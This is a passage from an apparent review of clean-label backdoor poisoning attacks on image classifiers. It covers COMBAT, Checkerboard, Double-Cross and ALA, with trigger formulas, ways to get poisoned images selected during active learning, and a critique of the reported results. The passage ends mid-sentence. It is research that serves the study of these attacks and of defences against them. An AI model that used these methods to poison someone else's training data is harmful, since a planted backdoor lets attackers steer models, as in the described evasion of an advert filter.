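A backdoor trained with a fixed trigger can also work when the trigger changes somewhat at test time. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a patch in the top-left corner responded to the same patch in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Wu and colleagues found that a stronger trigger at test time generally raised the success of Blended and SIG, which adds faint wavy stripes. An attacker can therefore put a faint trigger in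 the training data and use a stronger one later.

### How COMBAT trains a clean-label trigger

When the annotator is honest, triggered images help the attacker only if they belong to the target class. Triggered images of other classes train the network not to associate the trigger with the target class.

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, try to find a trigger that the network will learn even from correctly labelled images. Their generator $g$ takes an image and outputs a pattern with values between −1 and 1. The poisoned image is

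$$G(x) = \big(x + \eta\, Q(g(x))\big) * k$$

where $\eta$ limits the strength, $Q$ removes fine detail from the pattern and $k$ is a slight blur. This is a per-sample trigger.

The best generator depends on the victim's classifier, but the victim's classifier depends on the poisoned data that the generator makes. Huynh and colleagues deal with this by training the generator alongside a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model. They alternate between two updates:

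1. They train the surrogate on a batch in which some target-class images carry the current trigger. All the labels are correct, as they would be for the victim.
2. They adjust the generator so that the surrogate assigns triggered images of every class to the target class. Two penalties keep the pattern small and make sure that a separate clean model still classifies the triggered images correctly.

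The attacker then discards the surrogate and uses the finished generator to poison the dataset. The victim trains as usual.

Without the clean-model penalty, the generator tends to produce adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that fool an ordinary model without any poisoning. Triggers generated this way succeeded 91.29% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model trained without poisoned images. With the penalty, triggers succeeded 6.60% of the time on the clean model and 97.73% of the time on a poisoned one, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoned data.

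That result used a maximum pixel change of 10 brightness steps out of 255 and a 5% poisoning rate, which meant 2,500 images, or half of the target class. With the same settings, the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time on faces and 83.78% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It usually worked on victim models with a different design from the surrogate, but its success rate was only 23.11% on a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet subset. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the subset's 13,000 images were too few to train a transformer well.

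The alternating procedure works with several kinds of trigger. When the generator also received the desired target class as an input, a single attack could target all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a success rate of 99.07%. Huynh and colleagues also built input-aware and warping variants and describe their success rates as high, but the main paper gives no figures for either, so they add little to the comparison with fixed triggers.

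### A hidden trigger that mostly works without poisoning

Narisada, Hidano and Fukushima (2023), in *Fully Hidden Dynamic Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, wanted a clean-label trigger that varies by image and stays invisible at both training and test time. They built on an attack by Saha and colleagues, which hides the trigger in the training images but needs a visible patch at test time.

Take a source image $s$, say of a unicycle, and a target image $t$ of a partridge. Let $f$ be the network's internal representation of an image. The attacker makes two altered images, neither of which may differ from its original by more than $\epsilon$ at any pixel:

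$$\tilde{s} = \arg\min_{\lVert z-s\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(z)-f(t)\rVert, \qquad \tilde{t} = \arg\min_{\lVert z-t\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\rVert$$

The first image has been altered but still looks like a unicycle. The network represents it much like the partridge, and the attacker keeps it for test time. The second image looks like a partridge, but the network represents it much like the altered unicycle. The attacker adds it to the training set with its correct label, which should teach the network to classify images it represents like the altered unicycle as partridges.

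Narisada and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image network, to distinguish two ImageNet classes, and averaged the results over ten pairs of classes. With 100 poisoned images, which they count as 6.25% of the training data, and changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the attack by Saha and colleagues.

The new trigger fooled the unpoisoned model 99.8% of the time, so poisoning added 0.2 percentage points. The visible patch fooled that model only 2.2% of the time, so poisoning added about 53 points. Measured by what poisoning adds, the older patch attack is a much better backdoor, and the new one is mainly an adversarial perturbation.

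Poisoning contributed more when the changes were smaller:

| Poisoned images added | Success with changes of 1 step (%) | Success with changes of 2 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 63.8 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 79.4 |
| 200 | 13.2 | 84.0 |
| 400 | 17.8 | 90.2 |

With two steps, 400 poisoned images added 26 points, but 400 is a large share of a 1,600-image training set. Results also varied widely between class pairs. In a 20-class test with changes of four steps, the triggered images fooled the clean model 87.0% of the time and the poisoned model 98.4% of the time. The gain was much larger for one pair, in which triggered unicycles were classified as plungers 62% of the time before poisoning and 100% of the time after it.

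The attacker also needs the gradients of the victim's model, or of a similar one, to make each test image. An attacker who has those gradients can fool the model without poisoning its training data, and so has little reason to take on the extra work and risk.

### Deriving a fixed trigger from a formula

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for one fixed pattern that could be designed without a surrogate model, a generator or any data. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar brightness, so a change that alternates from pixel to pixel stands out, while one that follows a smooth gradient looks like ordinary variation.

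To make this precise, they ask how well a simple linear test could separate clean images from images with a pattern $\delta$ added at strength $\alpha$. Their measure of separation works out as

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together across natural images. The inverse gives most weight to directions in which natural images vary least. An attacker without data can't estimate $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar. They also use the same pattern in all three colour channels. The problem becomes choosing a value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel to maximise

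$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The first sum is largest when every pixel is the opposite of the pixels beside, above and below it. The second is largest when every value is 1 or −1. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide achieves both, whatever the constants are. The attacker makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and darker in a few target-class images and leaves the labels alone.

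The formula shows that the pattern is easy to separate from natural images under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that a network will learn it, which Yang and colleagues tested experimentally. They poisoned 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with changes of 10 brightness steps, and the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with no loss of clean accuracy. The same trigger moved at most 5.20% of images to the target class in a clean model, so the poisoned model had learned a backdoor. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded 74.41% of the time, or 95.87% with a stronger trigger of 15 steps at test time.

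The attack's success rate depended on the network and the data. With 20 poisoned images, it was 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes of 16 steps, it was 83.76% with 520 poisoned images and 59.23% with 460. The 520 images were only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, and an outsider would find it much harder to supply that large a share of one class.

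### Fixed and adaptive clean-label triggers compared

The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in order of increasing poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues ran the tests with 20 and 500 poisoned images, and Huynh and colleagues those with 25 and 2,500. None of the attacks requires control of the victim's training. Narcissus optimises a single pattern against a surrogate model and uses it unchanged. BAAT uses a pretrained image editor to change an attribute of each picture.

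| Attack | Trigger | 20 images, 0.04% | 25 images, 0.05% | 500 images, 1% | 2,500 images, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets with correct labels | Fixed patch | – | 0.8 | – | 5.5 |
| Label-consistent | Fixed patch on harder images | 0.6 | 0.8 | 23.1 | 65.7 |
| SIG | Fixed stripes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| Narcissus | Adaptive, then fixed | 0.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 89.1 |
| COMBAT | Adaptive, per-sample | 6.1 | 72.3 | 92.2 | 97.7 |
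| BAAT | Per-sample edit | 35.0 | – | 95.1 | – |
| Checkerboard | Fixed formula | 95.7 | – | 100 | – |

Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because trigger strength and other settings changed between experiments. SIG scored higher with 500 images than with 2,500, which the poisoning rate alone can't explain. COMBAT rose from 6.1% to 72.3% with five more images, but its trigger was also stronger, at 16 brightness steps instead of 10.

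The 20-image column has the closest match in trigger strength. All the attacks except BAAT had the same limit on pixel changes, and those that needed a surrogate model got one with the victim's architecture, which should have helped them. However, Yang and colleagues were testing their own attack, at a budget and strength that the other attacks' designers had not tuned for. With 500 images and each attack at its published settings, most of the difference disappears, and the fixed stripes of SIG and the adaptive patterns of COMBAT are within half a point of each other.

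The sample-efficiency argument explains only some of these results. With 20 images, the fixed checkerboard far outperformed both per-sample triggers, which fits the argument. But both per-sample triggers outperformed SIG and Narcissus, which also use fixed patterns. On the 100 ImageNet classes, BAAT reached 93.40% and the checkerboard 83.76%, though BAAT changed the pictures much more.

Yang and colleagues also compared several patterns with the same strength and 20 poisoned images. The one-pixel checkerboard reached 95.72%, vertical stripes 84.01%, horizontal stripes 58.44%, a checkerboard with two-pixel squares 33.93% and random noise 0.64%. A fixed pattern can therefore fail almost completely, and how much it stands out from natural images seems to matter more than whether it is the same in every image. The direct test would compare a fixed trigger with a varying one that is equally strong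 and distinctive, but none of these experiments does so.

COMBAT also did badly on small datasets. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, cut CIFAR-10 to 100 images per class and poisoned 20% of the target class, or 20 of the 1,000 training images (2%). COMBAT's success rate was only 10.77%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Its average over six small datasets was 22.70%. A poisoning rate that works on 50,000 images may therefore yield too few poisoned examples in the early rounds of active learning, when the labelled set is small.

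Xiang and colleagues had more success with their own trigger, designed for an attacker who poisons images made by a generative model to enlarge a small dataset. They optimise one shift against a surrogate and apply it to the generative model's compressed representation of every image. The resulting pixel changes vary between images, much as they do with WaNet's single warping field. The trigger averaged 71.74% success, against 7.86% for COMBAT on similarly enlarged datasets. A shared cue may matter more than identical pixels. The result also shows that an adaptive trigger can work well with little data, although they did not test the checkerboard.

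The checkerboard results are strong evidence that a clean-label attacker does not need an adaptive trigger. They also leave much less practical reason to use one when attack success is the only aim. Making the poisoned images took under 0.1 seconds, compared with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 seconds for most attacks that use surrogates or optimisation. An attacker might still want a different trigger for other reasons. For example, strong blurring of the input cut the default checkerboard's success to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues recovered part of it only with larger squares and five times as many poisoned images.

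The single-image result is the most worrying for active learning. If an attacker placed 20 such images in a pool, the selection step could leave out most of them and the rest could still plant a backdoor. This is an extrapolation, because Yang and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images without a selection step.

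## Experiments on getting poisoned images selected for labelling

Yang and colleagues' checkerboard needed very few poisoned images in the training set. But in active learning, images must first be selected for labelling, and most triggers don't make that more likely. A model will probably still classify a cat with a small square in the corner as a cat, with high confidence, so a rule that selects uncertain images will skip it.

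Two attacks, Double-Cross and ALA, try to get poisoned images selected for labelling by making the model more uncertain about them. Double-Cross optimises the trigger, while ALA keeps a ready-made trigger and alters the host image that carries it.

Earlier attacks on the selection step aimed to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attack in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* places examples on the decision boundary and also needs the labeller to give some wrong labels. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) uses small adversarial noise, again without a trigger. Double-Cross exploited the acquisition function to poison data four years before ALA, which Zhi and colleagues call the first framework to do so.

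### What the Double-Cross attacker can do

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) assumes that the attacker is an outsider and that the model's owner has already trained it and keeps retraining it. The attacker can upload unlabelled images and query the model, but does not know its design or weights and has no control over the labels.

One example attack targets a filter that blocks racist adverts. The attacker uploads harmless adverts with a faint trigger, and annotators correctly label them "acceptable". Retraining then links the trigger to that label, and the attacker can add the same trigger to racist adverts to get them past the filter. This is a clean-label attack because every uploaded image belongs to the target class.

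The attack has two versions. In the grey-box version, the attacker sees the model's probability for every class and knows the acquisition function. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted label and does not know the acquisition function. The victim in both is a stream-based learner that uses the margin rule, which sends an image to the annotators if the top two class probabilities differ by less than 0.3.

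### How the generator learns a trigger

The attacker trains a generator network on pictures of the target class. For each picture in a batch:

1. The generator turns random noise into a pattern.
2. The attacker measures the pattern's size, using the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the size is outside a set range, the generator gets a penalty and the attacker skips the remaining steps for that picture.
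3. If the size is acceptable, the attacker adds the pattern to the picture and queries the victim model.
4. The generator gets a penalty if the response suggests that the image would not be selected.

The loss for a batch of $n$ pictures is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

where $m_i$ is the size penalty and $S$ is the set of pictures whose patterns were an acceptable size. The selection penalty $s_i$ depends on what the attacker can see:

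$$s_i = \begin{cases} 100\,(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) & \text{grey-box} \\ 10 & \text{black-box, if the model predicts the target class} \\ 0 & \text{black-box, if it predicts another class} \end{cases}$$

On ImageNet, the acceptable sizes ran from 10 to 30. Suppose a batch of three patterns has sizes 35, 20 and 25. The first is too large, so it gets only a size penalty. If the other two images have margins of 0.1 and 0.5, their selection penalties in the grey-box version are 10 and 50, which average 30. Training to lower the loss pushes the generator towards faint patterns that leave the model undecided. The lower size limit stops the pattern from shrinking to nothing.

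The black-box penalty is a rough substitute for the margin. If the model misclassifies a picture of the target class, the model is probably not confident in its prediction, so the picture has a good chance of being selected.

Size penalties are added up because even one conspicuous pattern could alert an annotator. Selection penalties are averaged because an attacker whose image is not selected can upload more.

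### One trigger, made stronger at test time

The generator can produce a new pattern from each draw of noise, but the attacker puts the same pattern on every uploaded image. The loss doesn't measure whether the victim will learn the trigger, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rely on repetition. A model trained on many images with the same pattern and label learns to associate the two. The pattern also doesn't depend on the picture, so the attacker can later add it to any image.

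The trigger has to be faint in training because annotators see it and it has to satisfy the selection rule. Neither constraint applies at test time, so the attacker can multiply the same pattern by a larger number. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 0.75 in training and 1.125 at test time, making the trigger 50% stronger. Turner and colleagues had already suggested using a faint version of their corner pattern in training and a fully visible one at test time.

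Other mismatches between training and testing can hurt the attacker. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that fixed-trigger attacks are vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the one used in training. Strengthening a pattern keeps its shape and position, which probably explains why it helps. Weakening it lowers attack success, though sometimes only slightly. In one test in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), cutting the test-time strength by 30% lowered attack success from 99.65% to 91.62%.

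### Double-Cross on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, using 12 randomly chosen target classes. They report success rates above 90% for both versions of the attack, with no loss of clean accuracy. For the Rottweiler class, a simple noise trigger about as hard to see as the learned one succeeded about 60% of the time. Optimising the trigger therefore helped, but repeating an untuned pattern was enough to plant a moderately strong backdoor.

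Less than 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. In the Rottweiler experiment, 778 of the 1.2 million images carried the trigger and passed selection. That is about 60% of the size of an average ImageNet class, and all 778 had to be pictures of Rottweilers. The attack was less successful when the number of triggered images was capped at 512, and less successful still at 256.

Training the generator took at most about 520,000 queries to the victim, and fewer when it produced patterns of the wrong size, which used no queries. Stopping early made the trigger easier to see, but not necessarily harder for the victim to learn. Some generators produced good triggers with far fewer queries, but this depended heavily on their random starting point.

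Repeated retraining strengthened the backdoor. In these experiments, the victim trained on each triggered image once and then discarded it. Two passes with 256 new triggered images each gave a higher success rate than one pass with 512. With a weaker trigger on the Toy Terrier class, the success rate also rose to a high level over as many as 14 passes. The trigger was the same in every pass, so these results don't show whether retraining would also strengthen a backdoor whose trigger changes.

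For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they report only the black-box version, with 50 passes of retraining:

| Dataset | Average success (%) | Standard deviation across classes | Triggered images per pass | Target-class images per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.67 | 12.06 | 28 | 5,000 |
| SVHN | 48.14 | 8.02 | 283 | 7,326 |

The attack did worse on SVHN even though triggered images made up 3.9% of the target class rather than 0.6%. The generator settings may partly explain this, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tuned them on CIFAR-10 cats and reused them for everything else. They also note that effective noise is harder to make for small images than for the larger ones in ImageNet. Within CIFAR-10, too, more triggered images did not always come with a higher success rate. Over the 50 passes, the attack on trucks used 500 triggered images and succeeded 70.69%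 of the time, while the attack on deer used 972 and succeeded 67.63%.

The attacker has to supply 28 new images on each pass, or about 1,400 over the whole attack, whereas in ordinary training the victim sees the same poisoned images on every pass. Comparing the 28 directly with the 20 images that the checkerboard needed can therefore be misleading.

The size of the victim network made no clear difference to the attack's success rate, which was 82%, 73%, 64% and 78% on four CIFAR-10 networks of increasing depth, each with its own generator. The ImageNet triggers also met the default margin threshold of 0.5 in Amazon's SageMaker labelling service, where Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the attack with paid annotators.

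### How ALA alters the host image

Zhi and colleagues give ALA's attacker more access. In their white-box setting, the attacker has the current model's design and weights before each selection step and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool. The attacker cannot change labels or the original training data.

The victim is again a trained model, which must now adapt to unfamiliar images. To build the pool, Zhi and colleagues distorted each test image with blur, noise or other corruptions until the model misclassified it. This is a harsher change than most deployed models would face, because the model starts out wrong about every image in the clean pool. In each of ten rounds, 1% of the pool is selected for labelling.

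The attack works like this:

1. Rank the pool by entropy, so that the images the model is least sure about come first.
2. Go down the list, labelling images by hand, until there are enough from the target class.
3. Make 100 altered copies of each chosen image by adding noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness and contrast.
4. Add the trigger to every copy and keep the one with the highest entropy.
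5. Take the trigger off that copy and use it as the starting point for another set of copies.
6. After up to 15 repetitions, put the best triggered version into the pool.

Steps 3 to 5 are a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the best results. The trigger must be in place when the search measures entropy, because adding it can lower the entropy of a host image chosen for its uncertainty. Without the search, the entropy rule selected only 2.0% of the images poisoned with one trigger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, compared with 12.8% under random selection. The attacker had picked those images for their uncertainty, so the trigger must have made the model more confident about them.

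This search does not require white-box access. Entropy depends only on the model's output probabilities, which the grey-box attacker in Double-Cross can also see. Running 15 repetitions with 100 copies each for 50 images takes 75,000 evaluations, far fewer than Double-Cross's 520,000 queries, though ranking the pool would require additional evaluations. Zhi and colleagues did not test a version that relies only on queries.

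They tested whether an attacker could use a different model in place of the victim's. Poisoned images tuned on a model with another architecture, or another random starting point, did no better than under random selection. Standard techniques for making attacks carry over between models did not help. Different models have high entropy on different images, even when the models are about equally accurate. An attacker without the victim's weights would therefore need to query the victim itself, as in Double-Cross.

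### The SIG and CL triggers

Zhi and colleagues tried ALA with two existing triggers. SIG adds a wave of brightness across the picture. For an image $m$ pixels wide, the change in column $j$ is

$$v(j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{m}\right)$$

They set the frequency $f$ to 6 and the amplitude $\Delta$ to 50, which gives six light and dark bands and changes of up to 50 brightness steps out of 255. This amplitude is five times the 10-step limit in the checkerboard experiments, and the bands would probably be visible on a plain background. It is therefore hard to accept their description of the change as imperceptible, or the description of the SIG signal as invisible in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks.

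CL is the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. Before adding a fixed corner pattern, the attacker makes the host harder to classify by changing it to

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of a separately trained classifier with weights $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct label. Zhi and colleagues allowed changes of up to $\varepsilon = 32$ brightness steps. These changes differ from image to image, but they are not part of the trigger. At test time the attacker adds only the corner pattern.

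Both are fixed triggers. With CL, ALA alters the host twice, once to make it harder to classify and once to raise its entropy.

### How many poisoned images get selected

ALA's main measure is the selection rate, the share of poisoned images that the acquisition function picks over the whole run. A selection rate well above that of random choice means the attack has exploited the acquisition function. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for SIG. In each cell, the first number is without the genetic search and the second is with 15 repetitions. The budgets of 0.5% and 1% are shares of the pool.

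| Acquisition function | Selected, 0.5% budget (%) | Attack success, 0.5% (%) | Selected, 1% budget (%) | Attack success, 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 → 8.6 | 14.6 → 16.4 | 9.3 → 9.4 | 24.1 → 19.9 |
| Entropy | 29.1 → 89.4 | 29.7 → 43.7 | 16.1 → 73.6 | 30.5 → 48.1 |
| Margin | 14.6 → 35.5 | 21.0 → 30.0 | 12.1 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 38.1 |
| Least confidence | 28.5 → 95.8 | 27.1 → 48.2 | 16.7 → 82.0 | 34.4 → 52.2 |

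Most of the gain came early in the search. After five repetitions, the entropy rule selected 75.9% of the poisoned images at the 0.5% budget, and attack success was 43.6%, almost the same as after 15 repetitions.

The search raised selection of poisoned images much less under the margin rule. The search maximises entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability over many classes, while the margin rule uses only the two highest probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST with SIG, the margin rule selected 11.8% of the poisoned images after the full search, barely more than the 9.4% selected at random. An attacker who knew the victim used the margin rule could presumably optimise the margin instead.

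Altering the host could make the image more likely to be selected, or it could make the trigger easier to learn once the image is in training. The rows for random selection help separate these effects, because only the second can matter there. The search made no consistent difference in those rows, so most of ALA's advantage seems to come from selection.

At these rates, an annotator might accept any one poisoned image, but a whole batch would look very strange. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a 0.5% budget is 50 poisoned images and each batch has 100 images. Under the entropy rule, about 45 of the first 100 images sent for labelling were poisoned. With the 1% budget and the least confidence rule, about 82 were. All the poisoned images belonged to one class and carried the same bands.

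After five repetitions of the search, the entropy rule selected 75.4% of the poisoned images in the first round and only another 0.5 percentage points in the next nine. Those nine rounds took about 2% of the remaining poisoned images, whereas random selection would have taken about 9%. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the model, since the attacker had tuned the images to the version before retraining. The backdoor may also have contributed. Once a model has learned to associate the bands with the target class, it will be more confident about the remaining images of that class with the same bands, so the entropy rule will be less likely to select them. If so, using a fixed trigger reduces the number of poisoned images selected in later rounds.

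### ALA's attack success by dataset and trigger

The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for random selection, least confidence after the full search, and a control in which Zhi and colleagues put every poisoned image into the first batch.

| Dataset and trigger | Random, 0.5% | Least confidence, 0.5% | All included, 0.5% | Random, 1% | Least confidence, 1% | All included, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
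| CIFAR-10, SIG | 16.4 | 48.2 | 46.0 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, SIG | 18.1 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 21.6 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| SVHN, SIG | 64.6 | 87.8 | 91.6 | 84.4 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CL | 10.8 | 26.5 | 55.1 | 11.5 | 34.9 | 66.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CL | 13.3 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 23.8 | 47.6 |
| SVHN, CL | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

The paper's headline success rate of 94% comes from SVHN with SIG and a 1% budget. Random selection reached 84.4% in the same setting with just 11% of the poisoned images in training, so exploiting the acquisition function added only about 10 points. SIG's bands may push many SVHN images into the target class without any poisoning, but the results include no success rate for an unpoisoned model to check this. The CIFAR-10 results with SIG are better evidence for ALA because random selection did much worse there.

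The SVHN results are also noisy. With a 0.5% budget and random selection, success ranged from 51.1% to 74.0% depending on the length of the search, which should hardly matter when selection is random. The selection rates at that budget are unreliable too, because the paper lists identical numbers for SIG and CL, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Zhi and colleagues conclude that CL is ineffective in active learning and that it fails even when every poisoned image enters training. The second claim is true only on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, CL did better than SIG when all the poisoned images were included (the control), and worse when the acquisition function chose them. Missing images can't explain the whole difference, because at the 0.5% budget on CIFAR-10, least confidence selected 88.8% of the CL images, yet attack success was less than half that of the control. The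 control's results are the same for every search length, so it apparently used images that had not gone through the search. Perhaps the search's noise and blurring interfere with the perturbation that CL depends on.

In the full results for SIG, least confidence beat the control after 15 repetitions on CIFAR-10 at the 0.5% budget and on Fashion-MNIST at both budgets, although Zhi and colleagues call the control an upper bound. The differences are at most 3.3 points and could be chance.

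The selection rate of poisoned images correlated with attack success (0.698) across search lengths, rounds and acquisition functions on CIFAR-10. The link is plausible, but the reported p-value below 0.001 overstates the evidence because many data points are successive rounds of the same runs. Attack success also varied by target class. With SIG at the 1% budget, it exceeded 50% for more than half of the CIFAR-10 classes and 70% for some.

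Poisoning barely reduced clean accuracy. On the unfamiliar images, clean accuracy was never more than 1.4 points below that of a model trained without poison, and was often slightly higher.

Random selection weakened ALA considerably on CIFAR-10, which suggests one way to limit such attacks. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) had already tested a mixed selection strategy as a defence against poisoning in active learning. With such defences, a learner gives up some of the benefit of choosing informative examples.

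### Whether uncertain images make good hosts

A host image that the model is uncertain about is useful to ALA because the acquisition function is likely to select it, and it may also be useful in training. Turner and colleagues argue that examples a model gets wrong have larger gradients and so more influence on its weights. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) makes a similar argument for choosing hard images from the target class, because a model tends to use the trigger when an image is hard to classify by its content.

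This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that poisoning images with high entropy or low confidence was generally less effective than poisoning randomly chosen ones. But their attacks were dirty-label attacks, in which the image's content contradicts the target label, so the model needs the trigger to learn that label even when the image is easy to classify.

Two studies outside active learning tested how the choice of samples to poison affects an attack. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It poisons nodes for which the model gives the target class a low probability and spreads the rest fairly evenly across the other classes. The competing attacks all had higher success rates when they used this selection method. *Diversity Matters*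 (2026) finds that dirty-label attacks work better when the attacker poisons a varied set of images, chosen to cover the range of the clean data.

Defenders can also use uncertainty. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses entropy to choose training data without backdoor examples. Uncertainty could help both attackers and defenders because a poisoned image may have high uncertainty before the model learns the trigger and low uncertainty afterwards.

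### Variety against a consistent signal

Double-Cross and ALA both adapt to the learner, but neither gives each image its own trigger. On selection alone, separate triggers would have an advantage. Let $u(x)$ be the acquisition function's score for an image, with higher scores for more uncertain images, and let $T$ be the set of patterns faint enough to use. Then

$$\max_{t \in T} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i + t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t_i \in T} u(x_i + t_i)$$

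The left side is the best average score when all images share one pattern, as in Double-Cross, and the right side is the best average score when each image can have its own. The right side can never be lower, because an attacker who can choose separate patterns could still choose the same one for every image.

Varying the trigger can get more poisoned images selected without giving the model more examples of any one trigger. Suppose pattern A raises the first image's score to 0.9 and the second's to 0.3, pattern B does the reverse, and the learner selects images that score above 0.7. If the attacker puts A on both images, the learner selects only the first. Putting B on the second gets both selected, but the model still trains on only one example of A, plus one of B. The extra image helps the attacker only if A and B have something in common that the model can learn.

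ALA avoids this conflict by varying the host images rather than the trigger. For each image, it searches for an altered version $h_i$ that maximises $u(h_i + t)$, with the same trigger $t$ throughout, so each image is tailored for selection while the model still trains on one repeated trigger. Double-Cross uses a pattern that may be less than ideal for any single image, and compensates by uploading more images and strengthening the trigger at test time.

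The published success rates don't establish which approach is better, because the test conditions differed. On CIFAR-10, Double-Cross averaged 67.67% with only black-box access, while ALA with SIG reached at most 53.5% under least confidence, despite having the model's weights. But Double-Cross added new poisoned images in each of 50 passes, and it had a looser stream-based selection rule and a stronger trigger at test time. ALA put all its poisoned images into the pool at the start and used harder data.

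A per-sample trigger could still suit active learning if its patterns had something in common, as they do in WaNet and the steganographic attack. An attacker might tune such a trigger so that the pixel changes make the model uncertain about each image while the shared part remains learnable. Neither Double-Cross nor ALA tests this. Mendez puts varying triggers into an active learning loop, but poisons pool images at random and does not tune them for selection.

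## Experiments with warping and learned triggers inside the loop

Mendez tested WaNet and LIRA triggers in a complete active learning loop. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of each queried batch gave success rates near 90% with either trigger, compared with about 16% for small patches. However, WaNet and LIRA alter the whole image, so their advantage may come from that rather than from variation between images. In most of the experiments, the attacker poisons images after the learner selects them and changes their labels, which an outsider who only uploads images can't do.

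### The loop and its settings

Mendez used pool-based active learning with the least confidence rule and tested three networks: a small convolutional network (CNN) with about half a million weights, a ResNet with 11 million and an Inception network with 22 million. The table shows their average accuracy after training on the starting labelled set, before any selection or poisoning.

| Dataset | Starting set | Pool | CNN (%) | ResNet (%) | Inception (%) |
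|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 47,400 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| GTSRB | 785 | 31,024 | 60.2 | 30.7 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,200 | 47,400 | 38.7 | 22.8 | 14.1 |

In each round, the model selects 500, 1,000 or 1,500 images and then trains for five passes. The program takes the true labels from the dataset instead of having people label the images. In the post-query experiments, the attacker usually alters 1% or 5% of the batch. Most of the attacks are dirty-label.

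Mendez ran each setting with five random seeds for up to 15 rounds. By the end of the longest runs with batches of 1,500, the learner had labelled 47% of the CIFAR-10 pool and 73% of the GTSRB pool.

The result tables give one number per setting, with no spread across the seeds, so small differences mean little. They also give clean accuracy only as a drop from that of an unpoisoned model. This makes it hard to assess Mendez's conclusion that ResNet is more resilient than the small CNN. ResNet started at 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained for only five passes per round, so it may have learned the trigger slowly because its training was slow in general.

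### How the triggers differ from the original WaNet and LIRA

Nguyen and Tran draw WaNet's warping field at random. Mendez instead presents the warp as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(W(x;\theta)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \beta \cdot \text{Distortion}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the map of pixel shifts, $W$ applies it to the image $x$, and $f$ is the classifier. The first term favours warps that move images into the target class, and the second penalises large distortions. A warp found this way would be an adaptive trigger, unlike the warp in the original method. It is unclear whether the experiments used one, because Mendez sets only the strength $s$ and the number $k$, as in the original method, and describes no step that fits the warp to a model. The thesis is also inconsistent about $k$, calling it a kernel size, a grid size and a number of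 transformations.

Mendez doesn't mention WaNet's noise mode. Without that mode's decoys, the models may respond to almost any warped picture, a backdoor that would be easier to learn than the original. The clean-label experiment also uses $k = 8$, above the range that Nguyen and Tran judged almost invisible.

LIRA differs even more from the original. Doan and colleagues train a generator together with the classifier, but Mendez's attacker doesn't control training or have full access to the weights. Mendez describes the trigger as a pattern $\delta$ found by solving

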